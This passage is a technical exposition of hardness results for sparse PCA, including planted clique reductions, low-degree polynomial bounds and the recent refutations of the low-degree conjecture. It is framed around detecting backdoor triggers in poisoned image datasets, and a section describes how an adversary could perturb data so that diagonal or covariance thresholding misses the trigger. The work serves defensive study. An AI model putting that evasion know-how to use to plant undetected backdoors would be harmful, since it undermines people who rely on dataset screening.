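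The scan's nominal limit was also too low. The earlier calculation guarantees detection only when a is at least 0.7 at k = 16, or at least 0.5 at k = 55. With realistic constants, then, the scan would detect triggers that both simple tests miss when a is between about 0.7 and 1.15 at k = 16, and between about 0.5 and 0.62 at k = 55. The second range is only about eight colour steps wide. Better fast tests might narrow both ranges, particularly at k = 16, where covariance thresholding has a smaller logarithmic factor. The gap is therefore modest in a dataset of this size, and becomes large only when k and d are both much larger, as in high-resolution images.

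### Small changes to every entry

These thresholds all assume that the trigger is the only tampering with the data. d'Orsi and colleagues studied an adversary who may also slightly shift every entry of the data table, in both clean and poisoned examples. Each shift can be at most a constant times √(θ/k) · min(√θ, 1). At k = 16 and the diagonal test's nominal threshold, this is about 0.16 standard deviations, or ten colour steps. Much larger shifts would let the adversary plant a second sparse direction as strong as the first, which would mislead the exhaustive scan too.

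Diagonal thresholding fails under much smaller changes. The adversary stretches around its mean every coordinate outside the support, by a factor of about 1 + θ/k + √(log d/n). With constants set to one, this is a stretch of 8%, or typically about five colour steps per pixel. The largest variances then all lie outside the support, so the method selects the wrong coordinates. A defender who only wants to detect tampering would still succeed, because the largest variance is still too high. But an attacker could avoid detection by instead shrinking the support coordinates by about 2% across the dataset, which returns their variances to 1.

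To defeat covariance thresholding, the adversary adds several faint patterns outside the support. The patterns are too weak to pass the cutoff alone, but they line up with noise entries that do pass, and together these produce eigenvalues larger than the trigger's. The adversary uses more than log d patterns so that searching the span of the top eigenvectors is too slow. With only one pattern, the defender could search the span of the top two. Each entry changes by little more than 1/√n.

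When d is much larger than n, the adversary can defeat PCA by removing a little noise from the data along the pattern of examples that carry the signal, until the top eigenvalue falls back to its clean value. This works for θ between √(d/n) and d/n. The running example has 3,072 coordinates and 5,000 images, which makes d/n smaller than √(d/n), so the range is empty and the attack does not apply.

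The semidefinite relaxation is robust to any shift within the permitted size, because its optimum is an upper bound on the variance along all sparse directions, and small changes to the entries cannot raise that bound by much. The same holds for the exhaustive scan. So for spikes below the PCA threshold, a defender who wants robustness needs more computing time but loses almost no sensitivity. Above that threshold, d'Orsi and colleagues give evidence that no fast and robust method can match PCA when d is much larger than n.

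How closely this adversary resembles a real attacker depends on how much of the dataset the attacker controls. Someone who supplies the whole dataset can rescale the other 4,750 images, but someone who contributes only the 250 poisoned ones cannot. Ordinary preprocessing may unintentionally have similar effects.

Berthet and Rigollet reach a stronger conclusion by considering errors in the covariance matrix itself. If each entry may be off by √(log d/n), which is 0.04 here, no test can reliably detect a spike with θ below 2k√(log d/n). The proof adds half of the spike to the clean covariance and subtracts half from the poisoned one, which makes the two identical. The relaxation already succeeds slightly above this level, so the errors remove the gap between fast and slow tests by making the scan as weak as the relaxation. At k = 16 the level is θ = 1.28, or a = 1.3. A defender who knows the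 covariances of clean photographs only to within 0.04 cannot reliably detect a spike below that level, even with more computing time.

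## Evidence for the gap from the planted clique problem

All the fast tests described so far need a spike of strength near k/√n or √(d/n), but this does not rule out a better one. Nobody knows how to prove that a problem of this kind has no polynomial-time solution without assuming that some other problem is hard, so the available proofs are conditional. They show that a better fast test for sparse spikes would also improve the detection of planted cliques in random graphs, where decades of work have produced no comparable improvement.

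### The problem and the conjecture

The planted clique problem is to decide, from a graph alone, which of two random procedures produced it. The first procedure joins each pair of N vertices by an edge with probability ½, independently of the other pairs, and produces a null graph. The second produces a planted graph by choosing K of the N vertices at random, joining all of them to one another so that they form a clique, and joining the remaining pairs as in the first procedure.

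Small cliques also arise by chance. A given set of K vertices forms one with probability 2^(−K(K−1)/2), and for large N the largest chance clique has roughly 2 log₂ N vertices. For N = 10,000 this formula gives about 27, and the expected number of chance cliques of that size is only 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Searching all vertex sets of a size slightly above 2 log₂ N therefore detects any larger planted clique. The search takes about N^(log N) steps, up to constants in the exponent, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential in N.

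Fast methods need a much larger clique. A vertex has about N/2 neighbours, with a standard deviation of √N/2, and belonging to the clique adds about K/2. Counting neighbours therefore works once K is somewhat above √N. An eigenvalue method does slightly better. It uses a matrix with +1 for each edge and −1 for each missing edge. The noise in this matrix has eigenvalues up to about 2√N, and the clique contributes one of about K. For N = 10,000, these methods start to work with a clique of around 100 vertices.

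Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, state the conjecture as follows. If the clique size K stays below N^c for some fixed c < ½ as N grows, then for every randomised polynomial-time test, the probabilities of the two types of error add up to at least 1 in the limit. This is no better than always reporting "no clique" without looking at the graph.

### Reasons for believing it

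Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1990s. Brennan and Bresler list spectral methods, approximate message passing, semidefinite programming and several combinatorial approaches, all of which appear to fail when K is well below √N. Researchers have proved that some families of algorithms fail, including the Metropolis process, a random search that moves step by step between cliques, and statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through averages. Barak and colleagues proved in 2016 that low-degree sum-of-squares relaxations, a hierarchy of increasingly large semidefinite programs, also fail.

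Each proof of this kind covers only one family of algorithms. Bresler and Harbuzova (2025), in *Computational Equivalence of Spiked Covariance and Spiked Wigner Models via Gram-Schmidt Perturbation*, call the conjecture widely believed but note that each restricted family fails on some problems known to be easy. There may also be a way around the barrier. Frieze and Kannan, and later Brubaker and Vempala, showed that anyone who can compute a certain norm of a random r-dimensional array can find cliques of size about N^(1/r). Computing that norm is hard in the worst case, but its difficulty for random arrays is unknown.

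A proof of the conjecture is unlikely to come soon, because it would also show that P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find a large clique.

### What a reduction proves

A reduction from planted clique to sparse PCA is a fast randomised procedure that takes a graph, with no indication of whether or where a clique was planted, and outputs a dataset. It must turn a null graph into clean data and a planted graph into data with a sparse spike. Running the procedure on a graph and applying a fast spike test to the output would then be a fast test for the clique. The output distributions need only be approximately right. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the output distributions' distances from the intended ones sum to at most η, the clique test's two error probabilities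 sum to at most η more than the spike test's.

If cliques are hard to detect, so are the spikes. But a fast algorithm for cliques would not give a fast test for spikes, so the gap in sparse PCA could remain even if the clique conjecture is false.

These average-case reductions are harder to construct than those used to prove NP-completeness because they have to reproduce the target problem's whole distribution, including the noise, rather than only preserve the yes-or-no answer on each input.

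### From a graph to a table of data

Berthet and Rigollet had first shown that an improved guarantee for their semidefinite relaxation would contradict the clique conjecture. Later in 2013 they extended the result to all polynomial-time tests. Their construction works as follows:

1. Start with a graph on 2m vertices that may contain a planted clique of κ vertices.
2. Pick n vertices at random to become examples and m of the remaining ones to become coordinates. Discard the rest.
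3. For each example and each coordinate, write +1 if an edge joins the two vertices and −1 if not. Ignore all edges between two examples or between two coordinates.
4. Add d − m coordinates filled with random signs, and shuffle the order of the examples and the coordinates.
5. Multiply each example by a random sign.

Step 3 cuts a rectangular block out of the graph's adjacency matrix. The full matrix contains every edge twice, once on each side of the diagonal, but the block contains each pair of vertices at most once. A null graph therefore becomes a table of independent random signs. The coordinates are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so the covariance matrix is the identity.

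If the graph contains a planted clique, some of the clique's vertices become examples and others become coordinates. An edge joins each clique example to each clique coordinate, so the table contains a block of +1s. After step 5, each clique example has the same sign in all the clique coordinates, and that sign varies at random between examples. The random signs keep the average of every coordinate at zero.

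Suppose the graph has 20,000 vertices and a clique of 140, close to √20,000. A quarter of the vertices become examples (n = 5,000) and half become coordinates (m = 10,000). The table then has about 35 clique examples, which agree with one another, up to sign, on about 70 coordinates. They resemble poisoned images in which a trigger has overwritten about 70 values, at a poison fraction of 0.7%.

The strength of the spike follows from a short calculation. Let v have entries 1/√k on k of the clique coordinates and zeros elsewhere. For an ordinary example, the squared projection onto v averages 1. For a clique example, the k signs agree, so their sum is ±k and the squared projection is k²/k = k. Each example belongs to the clique with probability κ/(2m), so the variance along v is 1 + θ with

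θ = (k − 1)κ/(2m).

In the example with k = 70, this gives θ = 0.48, about half of k/√n. In general, if m is a fixed multiple of n and κ is near √m, then θ is a constant times k/√n. A fast test that could detect much weaker spikes would therefore detect cliques much smaller than √m. Every entry of the table is ±1, so every coordinate has a sample second moment of exactly 1 with or without a clique. The diagonal of the covariance matrix carries no signal here, so a test has to use the correlations.

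By the resulting theorem, if the clique conjecture is true, no polynomial-time test is reliable at spike strengths of order √(k^α/n) for any α below 2. As α approaches 2, this level nearly meets the one at which the semidefinite relaxation succeeds, so no polynomial-time test could do much to reduce the factor of √k that separates the known ones from the exhaustive scan. The theorem holds when n < d, k ≤ d^0.49 and k ≥ n^μ for some fixed μ between 0 and 1/(4 − α). The last condition excludes fixed k, for which the exhaustive scan runs in polynomial time.

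### From random signs to Gaussian data

This construction produces random signs, whereas the standard model of sparse PCA has Gaussian data. Berthet and Rigollet handled the difference by requiring the test to work for a wider class of distributions. As in their guarantee for the scan on non-Gaussian data, they assume only that sample variances converge about as fast as Gaussian ones. Each hypothesis is then composite, meaning that it contains many distributions, and a test has to be reliable for all of them. The theorem rules out a fast test with that property, but not a fast test that works on Gaussian data and fails on tables of signs.

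They argue that a useful test should be robust in this way. That is reasonable for a defender who cannot specify the distribution of clean photographs. But the hard cases in the proof are tables of random signs, which do not look like photographs either, so the theorem does not establish whether detection is hard for photographs.

Brennan and Bresler review the work that followed. In 2016 Wang, Berthet and Samworth used a similar family of distributions and established the same barrier near k/√n for estimating the direction v. In 2017 Gao, Ma and Zhou obtained the first hardness result for exactly Gaussian data, but only for θ below about k²/n. For k = 16 and 5,000 images, k²/n is 0.05, below even the scan's nominal limit of 0.13, so the result rules out only detection that was already impossible. The bound matches the fast tests only when k is near √n, where k²/n and k/√n are both near 1.

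Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel reached the same barrier in 2018 with a method called random rotations, which also shows where k²/n comes from. They first turn the 0s and 1s of the adjacency matrix into Gaussian numbers whose mean is slightly higher inside the clique's block. Then they treat the rows as coordinates and the columns as examples, and multiply by a random rotation that mixes the examples. The rotation leaves the distribution of pure Gaussian noise unchanged but spreads the clique's signal from k examples to all n, as the Gaussian model requires. The block has k² entries, each with a squared shift of roughly constant size, so each example receives a squared shift of about k²/n in total.

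Their paper also gave the first hardness results that match the fast tests when k is above √n and d is of the same order as n. For smaller k, the gap between k²/n and k/√n remained.

### The ranges Brennan and Bresler proved

Brennan and Bresler closed that gap in two ways. The simpler one starts from a support of size K near √n with θ near 1, where the rotation method already gives a matching bound. It keeps each coordinate with probability k/K and fills the others with fresh noise. This shrinks the support to about k coordinates and the spike strength in proportion, to about k/√n.

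This step also means that someone with a good fast test for 16-coordinate triggers could use it on a 55-coordinate trigger by replacing about 70% of the coordinates with noise. A spike at the PCA threshold, θ = 0.78, would become a spike on 16 coordinates with θ of about 0.23, the value of k/√n for k = 16. A test that beat the known fast ones at 16 coordinates would therefore beat them at 55 too.

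Each coordinate survives or not on a coin toss, so the number that survive is random. The theorem therefore applies to a slightly composite version of the problem, in which k and θ may vary by a relative amount somewhat above 1/√k. The data are exactly Gaussian.

Their other reduction avoids this variation. A clique appears in the adjacency matrix as a square block, sparse in both rows and columns. In a table of samples, the signal is sparse only across coordinates, so turning a graph directly into samples destroys part of the signal. In the sample covariance matrix, however, the spike also appears as a square block. The off-diagonal noise in this matrix has size 1/√n and the spike changes each entry in the block by θ/k, so the signal-to-noise ratio per entry is θ√n/k. That ratio is constant in the graph, and setting the two equal gives θ ≈ k/√n, whatever the size of the clique relative to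 √N.

The reduction therefore builds a sample covariance matrix first:

1. Fill in the diagonal. An adjacency matrix has only zeros there, whereas a spike also raises the variances of its support. The procedure hides the filled entries by embedding the matrix in a larger random one.
2. Make three copies of the result, with the clique in the same place but with independent noise and a weaker signal.
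3. Turn one copy into a Gaussian matrix with a raised block. Use random rotations on the other two to produce the cross terms between spike and noise that a real sample covariance contains.
4. Combine the three into a matrix distributed almost exactly like a sample covariance.
5. Take its square root and multiply it by a random matrix with orthonormal rows. The columns of the product are n independent Gaussian examples.
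6. Add pure-noise coordinates until there are d in total.

Unlike the entries of a random graph's adjacency matrix, those of a sample covariance are generally not independent. For clean data, the covariance entries become nearly independent Gaussians when the number of examples n is much larger than N³, where N is the dimension. The construction needs this condition, which limits the support sizes it can reach.

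The table below gives the resulting ranges, without constants. The last row comes from the 2018 paper.

| Form of the spike | Conditions | No fast test for θ below about | Clique assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| k and θ fixed, all nonzero entries of v equal | k up to n^(α/3) and d^α | k/√(n log n) | No fast test for cliques up to N^α, for one α < ½ |
| k and θ vary slightly | k well below √n, d ≥ n | k/√(n log n) | No fast test for cliques up to √N |
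| k, θ and the entries of v vary slightly | k well above √n, d of the same order as n | 1, up to logarithms | The same |

Under the full clique conjecture, α can approach ½, so the first row covers supports up to about n^(1/6). For supports between n^(1/6) and √n, hardness for a spike with fixed k and θ was still open in 2019.

### Very sparse spikes need a weaker assumption

The first row of the table also holds if the clique conjecture is partly wrong. If someone found a fast algorithm for cliques as small as N^0.2, but cliques of size N^0.1 remained hard, the k/√n threshold for sparse PCA would still hold for supports up to n^(1/30). In the earlier reductions, weakening the clique assumption at all lowered the hardness bound below k/√n at every support size. If cliques were hard only up to N^(1/3), those bounds would fall to the information-theoretic limit or below, leaving no gap.

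A fast test that improved on k/√n by a power of n at k = n^β would detect cliques of about N^(3β) vertices. A test that did so for arbitrarily small β would detect cliques smaller than any fixed power of N. Brennan and Bresler conclude that the gap for very sparse spikes does not depend on whether √N is the true barrier for detecting cliques.

Exhaustive search finds a clique in N^(log N) time, so the clique conjecture alone cannot rule out a spike test with a similar running time. Brennan and Bresler therefore start from a more general problem, planted dense subgraph, in which the hidden vertices are more densely connected than the rest but need not all be joined. When the difference in density shrinks slowly as the graph grows, no algorithm as fast as N^(log N) is known. If none exists, their reduction also rules out spike tests that fast, at spike strengths slightly below k/√n.

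The results also imply that finding the support is hard wherever detection is possible in principle but computationally hard. From one graph, the reduction can produce two datasets with the same hidden support and independent noise. If a fast method could recover much of the support from the first dataset, checking the variance of those coordinates in the second would give a fast detection test.

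### More examples than dimensions

The share of the gap that the clique conjecture explains depends on how n compares with d. According to Bresler and Harbuzova, the known reductions cover the entire hard region when n is of the same order as d and when n is larger than about d³. Between those sizes, they cover only supports up to n^(1/6). The running example, with 5,000 images and 3,072 coordinates, is closest to the first case. With the 120,000 images that the diagonal test would need at k = 16, it would fall between the two cases, and the reductions would not cover it because n^(1/6) is about 7. The belief that fast tests cannot do better for such supports rests on other evidence.

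Bresler and Harbuzova also connected sparse PCA to the sparse spiked Wigner model, in which the data are a single symmetric d × d matrix, λvvᵀ plus Gaussian noise. The noise entries are independent except where symmetry makes them equal. The two models correspond when λ = θ√n. Bresler and Harbuzova gave the first reduction that turns sparse PCA samples into such a matrix, whereas earlier reductions went in the opposite direction.

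The difficulty is making the noise independent without destroying the spike. The reduction first makes two copies of the data, adding fresh Gaussian noise to one and subtracting the same noise from the other, so that they share the same spike but have independent noise. It then applies Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation to one copy, which makes its columns perpendicular to one another and of unit length, and multiplies the result by the other copy. On clean data, the entries of the product are exactly independent. Most of the proof shows that a spike passes through the orthogonalisation almost intact. Further steps remove a leftover term that is sparse in only one direction.

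Together with the earlier reductions, this makes the two problems equivalent at the threshold of the fast tests when n is of the same order as d or larger than about d³. A fast algorithm that beat the threshold in one problem would yield a fast algorithm that beat it in the other, whether or not the clique conjecture is true. The new reduction shows only that the matrix problem is at least as hard as sparse PCA, so it adds no new reason to think that sparse PCA is hard. But researchers have studied the two models in mostly separate groups of papers, and the failure to beat the threshold in either model now counts as evidence that both are hard.

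### Applying the results to a dataset

The theorems describe what happens as n, d and k grow together. With their constants, they don't establish hardness at the size of the running example. For 5% errors, Berthet and Rigollet's proof needs m to be at least 800 times n, which means a graph of 8 million vertices for 5,000 images. For k = 16, the clique must then have at least 102,400 vertices. Fast methods can find cliques of around √8,000,000 ≈ 2,800 vertices or more in such a graph, so the reduction would start from an easy problem. The reduction through the covariance matrix doesn't establish hardness at this size either, because it needs n to be much larger than N³, which limits the graph to at most about 17 vertices for 5,000 images.

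So no theorem of this kind implies that a trigger on 16 colour values among 5,000 photographs is hard to find. For datasets of that size, the evidence is the measured and calculated limits of known tests. The reductions make it plausible that those limits reflect a real barrier that grows with k and d.

The hard supports in all these results are random. When the spike has fixed k and equal entries, a fast test that works for random supports can be made to work for every support, because the defender can first shuffle the coordinates, which makes all supports equally likely. An attacker who scatters the trigger over random pixels gets whatever protection the theorems offer, but one who uses a square patch does not, because the defender can search over patch positions directly.

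Brennan and Bresler's proofs also rely on the noise being Gaussian, because rotating Gaussian noise leaves its distribution unchanged. Brennan and Bresler list hardness under other kinds of noise as an open problem. Even with Gaussian noise, their results concern the single stretched cloud and not the two clouds of poisoned data.

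## Evidence for the gap from low-degree polynomials

Low-degree polynomials provide evidence for the whole gap, including the part that reductions from planted clique don't cover. Nobody can work out directly what every fast algorithm could do, so researchers study what polynomials of low degree in the data can do. For sparse PCA, they can calculate the limits of these polynomials, which match the thresholds of the known fast tests up to logarithmic factors. The same calculation estimates how long a slower test would need inside the gap. But extending the result from polynomials to all fast algorithms requires a conjecture, and two recent papers have refuted its general form.

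### The low-degree advantage

A polynomial in the data is a weighted sum of products of entries of the data table, and its degree is the largest number of entries in any one product. The sum of all squared data entries has degree 2. The sum of the squared entries of the sample covariance matrix has degree 4, because each covariance is a sum of products of two data entries. A defender can turn any polynomial f into a test by computing its value on the dataset and comparing it with a cutoff.

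The low-degree advantage is the best ratio of signal to noise that such a test can have:

Adv_D = max (E₁[f] − E₀[f]) / √Var₀(f), over polynomials f of degree at most D.

Here E₀ and Var₀ are the average and variance over clean datasets, and E₁ is the average over datasets with a spike on a random support. An advantage of 3 means that the spike moves some polynomial's average by three of its standard deviations on clean data. Wein (2025) notes in his survey of the method, *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, that the definition ignores the variance of f on spiked data, which makes the advantage easier to calculate. If the advantage stays bounded as d and n grow, no polynomial of that degree cleanly separates the two cases. A large advantage does not guarantee a working test, because the polynomial may fluctuate too much on spiked data.

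The best polynomial comes from the likelihood ratio L of spiked to clean data. For any f, E₁[f] = E₀[Lf]. Let L_D be the projection of L onto the polynomials of degree at most D, that is, the polynomial closest to L in mean squared error on clean data. The remainder L − L_D is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree at most D, so E₀[Lf] = E₀[L_D f]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio is then largest when f is L_D itself, which gives

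Adv_D² = E₀[L_D²] − 1.

With no limit on the degree, the right-hand side is the second moment of L minus 1. The information-theoretic limit earlier came from the same second moment, so the low-degree method repeats that argument with a restricted set of tests.

Researchers usually treat polynomials of degree about log d as a proxy for fast algorithms. Wein uses PCA to explain this choice. The sum of the p-th powers of a matrix's eigenvalues is a polynomial of degree p in its entries. Suppose that all clean eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1 and the spike adds one at 1 + c, for a fixed c > 0. For even p, the clean sum is at most d, while the spike alone contributes (1 + c)^p. The spike's contribution is larger once p exceeds log d / log(1 + c), so polynomials of logarithmic degree can detect the spike, as PCA does. To be safe, researchers try to show that polynomials of slightly higher degree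 fail too.

### How the overlap of two supports sets the advantage

Ding and colleagues carried out the calculation for spikes whose k nonzero entries are ±1/√k with random signs. Draw two such directions independently. Let S be the number of shared coordinates on which their signs agree, minus the number on which they disagree. The inner product of the two directions is then S/k, and the earlier formula for the second moment holds with S in place of the number of shared coordinates:

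E₀[L²] = E[(1 − θ²S²/k²)^(−n/2)].

To get E₀[L_D²], expand the bracket as a power series in θ²S²/k² and drop everything after the power D/2. For large n this is close to a truncated exponential series:

Adv_D² ≈ E[ Σ (nθ²S²/(2k²))^m / m! ], summed over m from 1 to D/2.

The truncation mainly affects pairs of directions with a large overlap. In the running example with k = 16 and θ = 0.37, two directions coincide, up to an overall sign, about once in 10⁴⁷ draws. Such a pair contributes about 10¹⁶⁰ to the full average, so the second moment is enormous. If D is 8, which is close to log d, the same pair contributes only about 6 × 10⁸, which is negligible given its rarity. The advantage is then about 0.6, so the best polynomial of degree 8 shifts by only about 0.6 standard deviations, although the exhaustive scan nearly always succeeds at this strength.

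At higher degrees, larger overlaps start to affect the advantage. At degree 24 the advantage is about 3, so the bound no longer rules out a useful test. But a general polynomial of degree 24 in the 15 million entries of the data table has about 10¹⁴⁹ terms.

For large d, the overlaps that matter depend on how k compares with √d, since two supports share k²/d coordinates on average:

- When k is well below √d, most pairs share nothing, and about one pair in d/k² shares a single coordinate. Such pairs contribute about (k²/d)e^(nθ²/(2k²)), which stays small until θ reaches about k√(2 log(d/k²)/n). Up to a constant, this is the level at which covariance thresholding starts to work.
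- When k is well above √d, a typical pair shares many coordinates, but their signs largely cancel. S is then close to a Gaussian variable with variance k²/d, and the average of the full series is about 1/√(1 − nθ²/d). This is finite only while θ is below √(d/n), the PCA threshold.

This sketch recovers both barriers at which the known fast tests stop working. Ding and colleagues made it rigorous, proving that the advantage stays bounded if θ is at most k/√(nD) and below about 0.57√(d/n), provided D is small compared with d and n. A slightly different condition covers values of θ closer to the PCA threshold. The theorem allows the ratio of d to n to vary, so it also applies between n ≈ d and n ≈ d³, where the clique reductions cover only very small supports.

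### Running times inside the gap

The bound fails once D exceeds k²/(θ²n). A polynomial of degree D has roughly d^D terms, so the calculation suggests that detection inside the gap takes time of about

exp(k²/(θ²n)),

up to factors in the exponent that grow more slowly than any power of d. In much of the gap this is sub-exponential, meaning that the exponent grows like d^δ for some δ between 0 and 1.

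When n is proportional to d, Ding and colleagues have an algorithm that achieves this running time. It guesses only part of the support:

1. Choose a number ℓ between 1 and k.
2. For every set of ℓ coordinates and every assignment of plus and minus signs to them, compute the variance of the signed sum, divided by ℓ.
3. Flag the dataset if the largest of these values exceeds 1 + θℓ/(2k).

A test that tries every guess of ℓ coordinates and their signs is the diagonal test when ℓ = 1 and the exhaustive scan when ℓ = k. The variance along a correct guess is 1 + θℓ/k. There are at most (2d)^ℓ guesses, so the largest sampling error is about √(ℓ log d/n). The signal grows like ℓ and the error only like √ℓ, so the signal exceeds the error once ℓ is above about k² log d/(θ²n). Trying all guesses of that size takes about d^ℓ steps.

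A second stage finds the support by splitting the data into two halves, as in Deshpande and Montanari's procedure. A partial guess of the support from the first half is enough to recover all k coordinates using the second half.

Inside the gap, the problem goes gradually from easy to infeasible. Doubling the number of images halves the exponent. Halving a, the change to each coordinate, multiplies the exponent by 16, because the exponent is proportional to 1/θ² and θ is proportional to a².

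### What the exponent means for a real dataset

The formula applies only below the PCA threshold, which at θ = 1 requires more coordinates than examples. It therefore does not apply to the running example, but it does apply to two larger cases, both with a poison fraction of 5%.

In the first case, the defender has 5,000 colour images of 64 × 64 pixels (d = 12,288), and the trigger changes k = 100 colour values by about 30 steps each. The exponent is 100²/5,000 = 2. In the second case, the defender has a million colour images of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels (d = 3 million), and the trigger changes k = 10,000 colour values by about three steps each. The exponent is 10,000²/1,000,000 = 100.

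An exponent of 2 is too small to be informative, because the factors omitted from the formula matter more than the formula itself. If ℓ = 2 were enough, the search would cover about 150 million signed pairs, which a computer checking a billion per second would finish in a fraction of a second. With the factor log d included, ℓ is 19 and there are about 10⁶⁶ guesses. The theorem by Ding and colleagues also contains a factor of 25, which would make ℓ about 470, larger than the whole support. At θ = 1 and with equal entries, their guarantee requires k to be at most n/(25 log d). This limit is 21 in the first case and about 2,700 in the second, so the guarantee covers neither trigger.

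An exponent of 100 corresponds to about 3 × 10⁴³ steps, or 10²⁷ years at a billion steps per second. That is far less than the exhaustive scan requires, since the number of supports it must check has about 29,000 digits, but it is still infeasible. The margin is smaller than it looks, because if the true exponent were a third as large, the search would take three or four days.

The link between logarithmic degree and fast algorithms is also loose at these sizes. In the running example at θ = 1, the largest eigenvalue is typically less than 2% higher for poisoned data than for clean data. By Wein's estimate, a polynomial would need a degree in the hundreds to distinguish eigenvalues this close, whereas log d is 8, yet PCA runs in seconds. The weakness of degree-8 polynomials on 5,000 images therefore does not show that fast tests fail at that size. The exponent helps predict how running time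 changes as images get larger or triggers fainter. To estimate the running time at a particular size, a defender would learn more by planting artificial triggers in clean data and running the known tests.

### Sum-of-squares bounds

The sum-of-squares hierarchy is a sequence of semidefinite programs that strengthen the semidefinite relaxation described earlier. They treat products of the unknown entries of v as separate variables and impose constraints that any genuine direction satisfies. The degree-t program includes products of up to t entries. Higher degrees give tighter relaxations, but the size of the program grows roughly like d^t.

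Hopkins, Raghavendra and colleagues (2017), in *The power of sum-of-squares for detecting hidden structures*, studied how high the degree must be. At θ = 1, the exhaustive scan needs about k log d examples. Before their work, it seemed possible that some algorithm could succeed with that few examples in quasi-polynomial time, such as d^(log d). Their lower bound suggests that sum-of-squares programs instead need a degree that grows like a power of the problem size, which makes their running time exponential in such a power. More generally, the bound rules out sub-exponential-time sum-of-squares algorithms that improve on the known spectral methods by a polynomial factor in signal strength. The paper only outlines the proofs and defers the details to a later version.

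The result is stronger than any that reductions from planted clique can give, because exhaustive search finds a clique in quasi-polynomial time. Sparse PCA appears to be much harder than planted clique for sum-of-squares algorithms. The calculation by Ding and colleagues is more precise because it identifies the exponent, but it applies to polynomials, not semidefinite programs.

Hopkins and colleagues also showed that, for a broad class of noise-tolerant problems that includes sparse PCA, a sum-of-squares program can do no better than the largest eigenvalue of a suitable matrix whose entries are low-degree polynomials in the data. They conjectured that a single low-degree polynomial would do just as well. If so, calculating the advantage would be enough to predict when sum-of-squares programs fail. Their theorem does not imply the conjecture, because the largest eigenvalue of a matrix need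 not be close to any low-degree polynomial in its entries.

### The low-degree conjecture

In his 2018 doctoral thesis, Hopkins proposed that, under certain conditions, all fast algorithms fail when low-degree polynomials fail. In the version for graphs, each possible edge among N vertices appears independently with probability 1/2 under the null distribution. The planted distribution can be any distribution that relabeling the vertices leaves unchanged. If the advantage stays bounded up to degree (log N)^(1+c) for some c > 0, the conjecture predicts that no polynomial-time test can reliably tell the planted graph from the null once a fixed share of the possible edges is randomly resampled. A more general form predicts that a bounded advantage at degree D rules out tests much faster than N^D.

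Each condition excludes a known exception. Low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish random linear equations modulo 2 that have a common solution from those that don't, yet Gaussian elimination can do so quickly. It fails when a small share of the equations are wrong, so the conjecture requires tests to tolerate noise. Lattice algorithms, which beat low-degree predictions in some noiseless clustering problems, are similarly sensitive to noise. The symmetry condition excludes error-correcting codes whose bits have known positions. Any few bits of a random codeword can look like coin tosses, but a decoder recognises the whole codeword even with some errors.

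Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, built a counterexample to the general form of the conjecture that satisfies both conditions. They hide a Reed–Solomon code, which stores a message as the values of a polynomial over a finite field, in a graph with randomly relabelled vertices. Small groups of edges are exactly random, so the advantage is zero up to a degree close to N when the noise is weak. Under the conjecture, detection would therefore take nearly exponential time. But a test can guess which roughly log N rows of the adjacency matrix encode the evaluation points and values, then run a decoder that tolerates heavy noise. Trying all guesses takes only about N^(log N) steps.

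This left open whether the conjecture held for polynomial-time tests. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, showed that it does not. In this construction each vertex has a hidden string whose length is a constant multiple of log N bits. Polynomials modulo 2 turn the string into a longer vector, and a random bilinear form combines the vectors of two vertices into the value of the edge between them. For any fixed r of at least 3, every set of up to about (log N)^(r−1) edges is exactly uniform, which makes the advantage zero up to that degree. The following test nevertheless detects the structure:

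1. Pick a number of anchor vertices proportional to log N, and √N other vertices.
2. For each of the other vertices, write down its edges to the anchors as a string of 0s and 1s.
3. Extend each string with the products of its bits, where the largest number of bits in a product is a small constant times log N.
4. Make the extended strings the columns of a matrix, and flag the graph if the columns are linearly dependent modulo 2.

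In a null graph, the columns are almost certainly linearly independent. In a planted graph, the entries of the noiseless columns are values of polynomials of limited degree in the hidden bits. These polynomials form a space with far fewer dimensions than there are columns, so the columns must be dependent. Noise corrupts many columns, but if its rate is sufficiently low, enough columns stay intact to preserve a dependence. The test takes time proportional to the size of the graph. A version with Gaussian data and weak Gaussian noise works the same way. Mao developed the proofs with the help of ChatGPT models and reports having checked every one independently.

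### Whether sparse PCA shares the weakness

Both constructions hide a code, so many entries together obey algebraic relations while any few of them look perfectly random. The signal of a sparse spike, in contrast, is already present in pairs of coordinates, as a covariance of size θ/k that low-degree polynomials pick up only weakly. The definition of the model creates no relations that a decoder or a rank calculation could exploit. The counterexamples therefore give little direct reason to expect a fast test for sparse spikes.

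The refutations of the low-degree conjecture remove a general argument for the gap. Buhai and colleagues list sparse PCA among the problems that satisfy the conjecture's conditions, so its hardness would have followed from the conjecture. The argument is even weaker for the version of sparse PCA with separate examples, because its data table has rows and columns of different kinds. Buhai and colleagues show that, for such tables, their construction already has a polynomial-time test. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude low-dimensional algebraic structure that remains easy to detect after noise is added. Finding a natural condition that does this is an open problem.

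Another counterexample from Buhai and colleagues is closer to a defender's situation. It consists of two distributions of random N × N matrices, both unchanged by rotation. The advantage tends to zero up to a degree of about N^(1/3), yet the largest eigenvalue distinguishes them, even with noise. The conjecture does not cover this case because the entries of the null matrix are not independent. Pixels in clean photographs are not independent either, so a small advantage calculated for a realistic model of photographs would not by itself be good evidence that spectral tests fail.

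### What low-degree bounds still support

Before Mao's refutation, Wein distinguished a cautious reading of low-degree bounds from an ambitious one. On the cautious reading, a bound rules out a family of algorithms that includes polynomial tests, many spectral methods whose matrices have a clear gap between signal and noise eigenvalues, and some forms of approximate message passing, which improves an estimate over repeated rounds. This reading does not depend on the conjecture, so the refutations do not affect it. For sparse PCA, it means that beating the known thresholds would take a method that low-degree polynomials cannot approximate.

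The ambitious reading takes the degree to predict running time for all algorithms. Wein's case for it is mainly empirical. In a long list of problems, including planted clique, community detection and sparse PCA, low-degree polynomials stop working where the best known fast algorithms do. Wein warns against overconfidence and limits the claim to "natural" problems, while acknowledging that nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of "natural". Mao's example is highly artificial, so it does little to weaken this evidence, but it shows that noise and symmetry are not enough to define the class.

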